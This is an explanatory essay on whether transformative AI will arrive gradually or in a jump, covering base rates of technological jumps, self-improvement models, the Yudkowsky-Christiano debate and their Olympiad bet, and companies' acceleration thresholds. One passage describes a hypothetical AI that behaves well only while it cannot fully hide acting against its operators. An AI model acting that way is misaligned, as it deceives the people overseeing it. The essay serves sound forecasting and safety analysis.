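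Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, followed 25 technologies in six markets for a total of 804 technology-years. Their Step And Wait model, in which performance stays level for a while and then rises in a step, predicted performance better than traditional smooth curves such as the S-curves forecasters often fit to new products. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip performance doubles every year or two, did not hold for all technologies even within one market.

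The study also found that technologies that had already improved many times tended to take smaller steps with shorter waits, while those with long average waits continued to take large steps. A forecaster who sees no progress for several years in a technology with long average waits should therefore be prepared for a large improvement and not assume that progress has ended. Having more competitors was associated with smaller steps and longer waits.

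A large step isn't necessarily a jump in AI Impacts' sense, because the formula for a jump's size subtracts the years of waiting before it. Sood and colleagues were predicting steps rather than counting advances a century ahead of schedule, and their 804 technology-years of data could hardly have supported such a count. At a rate of 0.1% a year, that much data would contain 0.8 large robust jumps on average, with a 45% chance of none. To expect even ten, a researcher who chose technologies without regard to jumps would need about 10,000 technology-years.

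## What past trends can show about the arrival of transformative AI

Most technologies have improved in steps small enough for people to adapt to, and many forecasters expect the same of AI. AI Impacts and Christiano have each defended a version of this argument, which has three premises:

- Large jumps are rare on measures that people value and work hard to improve.
- The usefulness of AI systems is such a measure.
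- AI has no special feature that makes a jump much likelier than in other technologies.

If all three are true, weaker but already powerful AI systems should come before transformative ones, and people should see the change coming. AI Impacts finds the known arguments for a jump unconvincing, but it treats the question as open because many people who have studied it disagree.

### How far the base rate reaches

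AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years when it reviewed these arguments, and it called the base rate extremely low. It later found 63 events that produced jumps of that size. Anyone arguing for gradual arrival therefore has to assume a higher base rate than the review did, although large robust jumps are still rare in any one trend.

A bigger difficulty is that AI Impacts counted jumps of ten years or more, and much smaller ones would matter for AI. If ability doubles every four months, a two-year jump would put a system at 64 times the level the trend predicted for that date. A government that had expected two more years to write its laws would have no time left. The record of ten-year jumps in ships and bridges is therefore a poor guide to how often AI will make two-year jumps.

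The evidence that jumps are rarer on measures people value is also thin, and intercontinental missiles are a clear exception.

Whether people have been working hard on the relevant measure is often debatable too. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano attributes its fast progress to the very small investment in earlier Go programs. Individual programmers had written many of them, so a large laboratory could quickly do better. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading proponent of sudden arrival, replies that companies were already spending billions on better software, but not on systems like AlphaGo.

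Work on a Go program can be counted as part of a narrow field, computer Go, or a broad one, software. A defender of gradual progress can therefore explain almost any jump afterwards by defining the field narrowly enough that few people were working in it. To make a prediction, the defender has to name the field and estimate the effort in advance. For AI, that means deciding whether the money now spent on chatbots and coding tools counts as effort towards the ability that will turn out to matter most.

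### Arguments that AI is different

AI Impacts reviews eleven reasons to expect a jump from AI in particular. The most discussed rests on the gap between humans and other apes. Only humans build spacecraft, though chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, so a small change in design may produce an enormous change in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that by this standard humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids. Engineers who aim for useful intelligence should be able to build the intermediate versions that evolution did not select for. Humans may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group share what its members learn.

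Yudkowsky thinks this is irrelevant. He argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities together, some fairly small change to an ape's brain must be enough to produce them. AI researchers could then find a similar change, whatever evolution was selecting for. He is right that the difference between evolution and engineering gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress, but it does weaken the case for a jump, which here rests on a single example.

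Progress could also jump if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm that researchers haven't found yet. AI Impacts argues that simplicity can't often cause jumps, because people have invented many simple things and jumps are rare. This argument is untested, since AI Impacts did not sort inventions by simplicity when it counted jumps. If deep learning is already the right algorithm, further progress will come mostly from adding computing power, which has usually grown steadily.

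Extra computing power might bring outsized gains, as larger brains seem to have done in our ancestors. But if adding hardware is such a cheap way to improve AI, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it before they get near human-level ability. Developers have spent heavily on larger models, which supports this argument.

Software is also easy to copy, so a company with one human-level system could soon run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts points out that every program can be copied this easily. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it can't create one on its own.

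The argument from uneven skills is that a machine good enough to replace a person at the hardest part of a job will be far better than the person at the rest. AI Impacts replies that machines have often replaced older methods, so if jumps are rare, such replacements can't usually cause jumps. Its own data somewhat weaken this reply, since four of the ten events with large robust jumps came when a new technology first became able to cross the Atlantic.

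AI might become far more valuable once it is slightly better than people, because people do almost all the world's work. AI Impacts doubts that human-level performance is a sharp threshold. People differ widely in skill. Chess programs, for example, took about 30 years to go from beating amateurs in tournaments to beating the world champion. A machine can also overtake people at one task long before another.

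If each of eleven weak arguments for a jump had an independent 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 20%. The true figure would be lower, because several of the arguments overlap and would probably fail together. Christiano answers that most of them are just as compatible with smooth acceleration, in which case they are not evidence for a jump.

### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

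The remaining argument is that AI will improve itself. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two hypotheses that people often conflate. The first is sudden emergence, in which AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until an abrupt jump produces extremely capable ones (wiki page, *Sudden emergence*). The second is an explosive aftermath, in which ability grows extremely fast once AGI exists.

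AGI could arrive abruptly without explosive progress afterward, or the reverse. It could appear suddenly and then improve slowly because each further gain takes a lot of resources. It could also develop over decades and then accelerate once AI systems do most of the research. Evidence that progress will be explosive after AGI is therefore not evidence that AGI will arrive abruptly. Self-improvement is mainly a reason to expect explosive progress after AGI, although AI Impacts notes that self-improvement could begin when AI reaches human level at AI research, possibly well before it reaches human level at everything else.

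AI Impacts accepts that such a feedback loop may exist, but notes that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate the world. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives a reason to expect this one to slow down too. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. For example, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

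A simple equation shows when a loop can keep going despite this. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = c · R · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder as A rises. If people do all the research and their effort stays the same, growth slows down for any β above zero. Now suppose AI systems do the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1−β):

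- If β is below 1, growth keeps speeding up.
- If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If β is above 1, growth slows down.

Progress can keep getting harder and still accelerate, as long as researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. In Thorstad's example of computer chips, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while hardware capacity doubled about every two years. That is about 4.2 halvings of productivity over about 21.5 doublings of capacity, which makes β about 0.2. In this equation, a β of 0.2 would give accelerating growth if research effort had risen in proportion to the chips' capacity, although Thorstad cites the fall in productivity as evidence against runaway growth.

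Better chips did not make chip progress accelerate, because chip research also needs people, factories and time for experiments. AI research needs experiments too, and these take computing power that better software does not create. Suppose that doubling a technology's performance, A, raises effective research effort by a factor of only 2^s, with s below 1, because other inputs stay fixed. Suppose also that each doubling of A multiplies the effort needed to sustain the same growth rate by 2^β. Growth then accelerates only if s is greater than β. Nobody knows either number well for AI, and the value for chips may be very different from the value for software.

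Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long acceleration would have to last. A well-known model from 1960 fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Population grew very fast for a while, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then growth slowed. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become smarter than people by as much as people are smarter than mice, which would take acceleration over several orders of magnitude. His objections are weaker against a shorter burst. A tenfold improvement within a year would fall far short of that claim but could still overwhelm the people in charge of the AI.

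### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a hostile commentary on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argues that transformative AI will arrive gradually. The two then debated in writing, mostly about whether steady progress in a technology leads to steady progress in its effects.

Yudkowsky accepts that every technology has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the design will have even 10% of the impact. He says that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower, and that no one launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions. Historians will always be able to find a forerunner of the first dangerous AI, but that forerunner may have done nothing to alarm anyone.

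He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron can release more neutrons and a small change in the average number released can greatly change the result. If each neutron leads to 0.999 others on average, a single neutron produces a chain of about 1,000 before the reaction dies out. If each leads to 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons would have fallen to about 0.005% of the original at the lower rate, or grown to about 22,000 times the original at the higher rate.

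As the average number of new fissions caused by each fission in a nuclear pile rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999, the length of the chain rises from 10 to 100 and then 1,000. Anyone who measures this growth has plenty of warning before the reaction becomes self-sustaining. The physicists who built the first pile tracked it as they added layers, and used it to predict which layer would bring the pile to that point. To get similar warning, an AI developer would need an equally good measure of how much its systems contribute to their own improvement.

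Christiano expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow visibly. He argues that at some point AI will make the whole field progress twice as fast. Doubling the speed again might take another six months, then three, and so on. He asks why AI should overtake human researchers only when it can double its own ability in ten seconds, and not much earlier, when it takes about as long to do so as human researchers would.

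Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how often people leave valuable opportunities unexploited. Christiano thinks this is uncommon in large, competitive industries. He argues that if spending a billion dollars on some approach would transform the world, spending less on it should already have made a large profit, and somebody would have done it. Yudkowsky replies with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that innovation depends on "secrets", things people could find out but few yet know. The Wright brothers, for example, spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport, but they worked on the right thing.

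Christiano's argument depends on investors having money and recognising the promising approach early. Chip makers meet the second condition better than the inventors of the aeroplane did, and AI companies may fall somewhere in between. He concedes that a sudden rise in spending could produce a jump. He says his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total investment went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

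Yudkowsky and Christiano expect different economic effects from AI partly because they disagree about regulation. Yudkowsky thinks governments will keep weaker AI from having much effect, just as a vaccine can take a day to design and years to get approved for sale. Economic output might then grow at an ordinary rate until a system appears that can ignore the rules. Christiano doubts that every country would stop companies from using AI to build factories, robots and solar panels.

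| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output before any AI catastrophe | Very likely grows 10% in some year | Probably stays near its trend, though 10% growth is possible |
| Investment beforehand | Hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions | May be just as large, but not in the approach that matters |
| Progress through the human range | Slow on many tasks | Could be very quick once a system generalises widely |
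| Income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model | Perhaps below $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | Could stagnate for five years or take a massive leap in two |

Ordinary economic growth since then fits both views. Christiano complained that he could not tell what Yudkowsky's view ruled out, and said that nobody should claim credit for predictions they never made. Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction is about the last moments before a catastrophe, which makes it almost useless for a bet.

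A vague forecaster can still lose to a precise one if both state probabilities. Suppose the precise forecaster gives 60% to a range for Codex's income, and the vague one spreads the probability more widely and gives that range 20%. If the income falls within the range, the precise forecaster does three times as well. If it falls outside, the vague forecaster does twice as well, having given that outcome 80% rather than 40%.

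### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition for school students. Contestants attempt six very hard problems worth 42 points in total, and about 8% of them win gold. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

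In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five problems and scored 35 points within the normal time limit, and that IMO coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI had announced its own result two days earlier. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as DeepMind's, notes that the two models got the same score and both failed only on problem 6.

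The wording of the bet was somewhat ambiguous because the two men had at different times given the deadline as the end of 2025 and as the contest itself. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, which required an AI built before the contest. He later agreed that the prediction market on the question should resolve to yes.

Christiano worked out before the result how much it should count. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because the ratio would have been 92% to 84%. Someone who had trusted the two equally and knew nothing else about them would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Several commenters thought even this was too large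 a change for a question on which neither man had spent much time.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change implies that he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. He added that the changes would be somewhat smaller if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. By his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which both models failed.

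The bet is much weaker evidence about jumps. As Christiano pointed out beforehand, there was almost no trend in AI's performance at the IMO to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in proving theorems. A surprising result there could not refute his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. By 2024 the field was becoming more crowded. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points that year, one short of gold, although experts had to translate the problems and the systems took two to three days. Anyone forecasting after that result would have given gold in 2025 a much higher chance than either man had.

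The gold medals also slightly favour Christiano's account over Yudkowsky's on whether one project could suddenly leave the rest behind. Two competing companies announced the same score within days of each other, so neither seems to have had an important secret that the other lacked. Yudkowsky was closer, however, on how soon AI would reach this level.

### What a jump would change

AI Impacts says a jump on the way to AGI would make three things more likely: one group gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, a single deployment that matters more than all the others, and other very sudden events. It thinks the first two arguably require a large jump. If so, how important it is to plan for them depends on how likely such a jump is.

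Astral Codex Ten explains that if progress is gradual, developers can study AI systems slightly below human level and governments have time to get involved, so nobody has to get everything right in advance. The drawback is that nobody is in control, because many companies and countries influence the outcome. A sudden takeoff would come with little warning, and much would depend on whoever ran the leading project.

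Smooth growth can also give one project an overwhelming lead if it is fast enough. Suppose a company stays exactly three months ahead of its nearest rival while the doubling time falls:

| Doubling time | Leader's ability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | about 90 times |

The leader never departs from a smooth curve, and its lead in calendar time never changes. Rivals might steal or copy its methods and catch up, but they would have to do it within weeks. If the doubling times themselves halve, from 12 months to 6, then 3 and so on, they add up to only 24 months. A regulator would then have less than two years from the start of the first doubling until growth became impossibly fast. (Real growth would hit some limit before that.)

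Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee that testing weaker systems will reveal how stronger ones behave. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has good reason to behave well, because the operators would catch it. A slightly more capable system that can hide everything has no such reason, so a rise of a few percentage points in the ability to conceal changes the AI's behaviour completely. This assumes that the weaker system already plans that far ahead, which developers could try to test for directly.

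Smooth growth makes a single decisive deployment less likely. If each system is only slightly better than the last, the first one that could do serious harm arrives when nearly equal systems are already in use, some of them to defend against such harm. The exception is an ability that developers have kept private, because everyone outside the company encounters it all at once.

### Acceleration as a warning sign

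Some AI companies now treat faster progress as a danger sign in itself. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI research, defined roughly as AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

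OpenAI used a stricter test in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. One way a model could reach the highest risk level for self-improvement was to produce a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

Both tests depend on a change of slope, and neither works without a fixed starting period. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 40% every year. After two years it is nearly double the pace of the starting year, and after five it is more than five times as fast, but it is never double the pace of the year before. A company that keeps updating its baseline could therefore see progress accelerate greatly without ever reaching its threshold. OpenAI's version avoids this by fixing its baseline at 2024. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used average progress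 from early 2018 to early 2024, which the company estimated at 35-fold a year in effective computing power. Two years of such progress in one would increase effective computing power more than 1,000-fold.

Comparing progress before and after a fixed date doesn't show what caused a speed-up. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, but human researchers developed the reasoning models that seem to explain the change. Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people. To attribute a speed-up to AI, the company has to estimate how fast it would have moved with the same staff and computing power but without AI's help.

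*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the programming for AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and more cheaply. The forecast then estimates how many years human researchers would need for each later step without help from AI or extra computing power for training, and how many times faster AI would make the work.

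| Step | Years for humans alone | Speed-up at start | Speed-up at end | Rough time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 times | 25 times | 5 months |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 | 25 times | 250 times | 4 months |
| To an AI vastly better than people at every mental task | 95 | 250 times | 2,000 times | 2 months |

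The last column assumes that the speed-up rises by a constant factor for each unit of progress. If a step takes Y years for humans, and the speed-up goes from m₁ to m₂, then

time with AI = Y · (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The three steps take about ten months in total, close to the median of about a year in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. By the usual formula, AI would end up more than a century ahead of the human-only trend. But no single advance has to be unusually large, because the lead comes entirely from progress speeding up.

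The inputs are very uncertain. The 80% range for the 19-year step runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and for the 95-year step from 2.4 to a million years. The date of the final step therefore ranges from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025, the two added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and they have since published a revised model. Writing the gaps in years lets people debate each one separately, but it adds no evidence about their size.

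Even the first speed-up is hard to pin down. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. If programming takes up a share p of research time and nothing else changes, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − p + p/100)

This is slightly less than 2 when p is one half. Reaching 5 requires programming to take about 81% of the time, or faster programming to change how people do the rest of the work. That might happen, for instance, if researchers had time to check their code much more carefully before running expensive experiments.

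Nobody can observe the human-only trend directly, because the leading companies already use AI throughout their research. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as progress without any AI from after 2024. A company could estimate this trend by giving similar projects to teams with and without current AI tools, though keeping one team on old tools for long would be expensive. Surveys of researchers cost less but rely on their guesses about work they didn't do.

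A threshold based on sustained acceleration also delays the warning it provides. If the pace of progress doubles and a company waits six months to confirm that the change will last, it makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year. In a transition like the one Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, those six months would be about half the time available. If the change came as a single jump, there might be no acceleration to detect beforehand.
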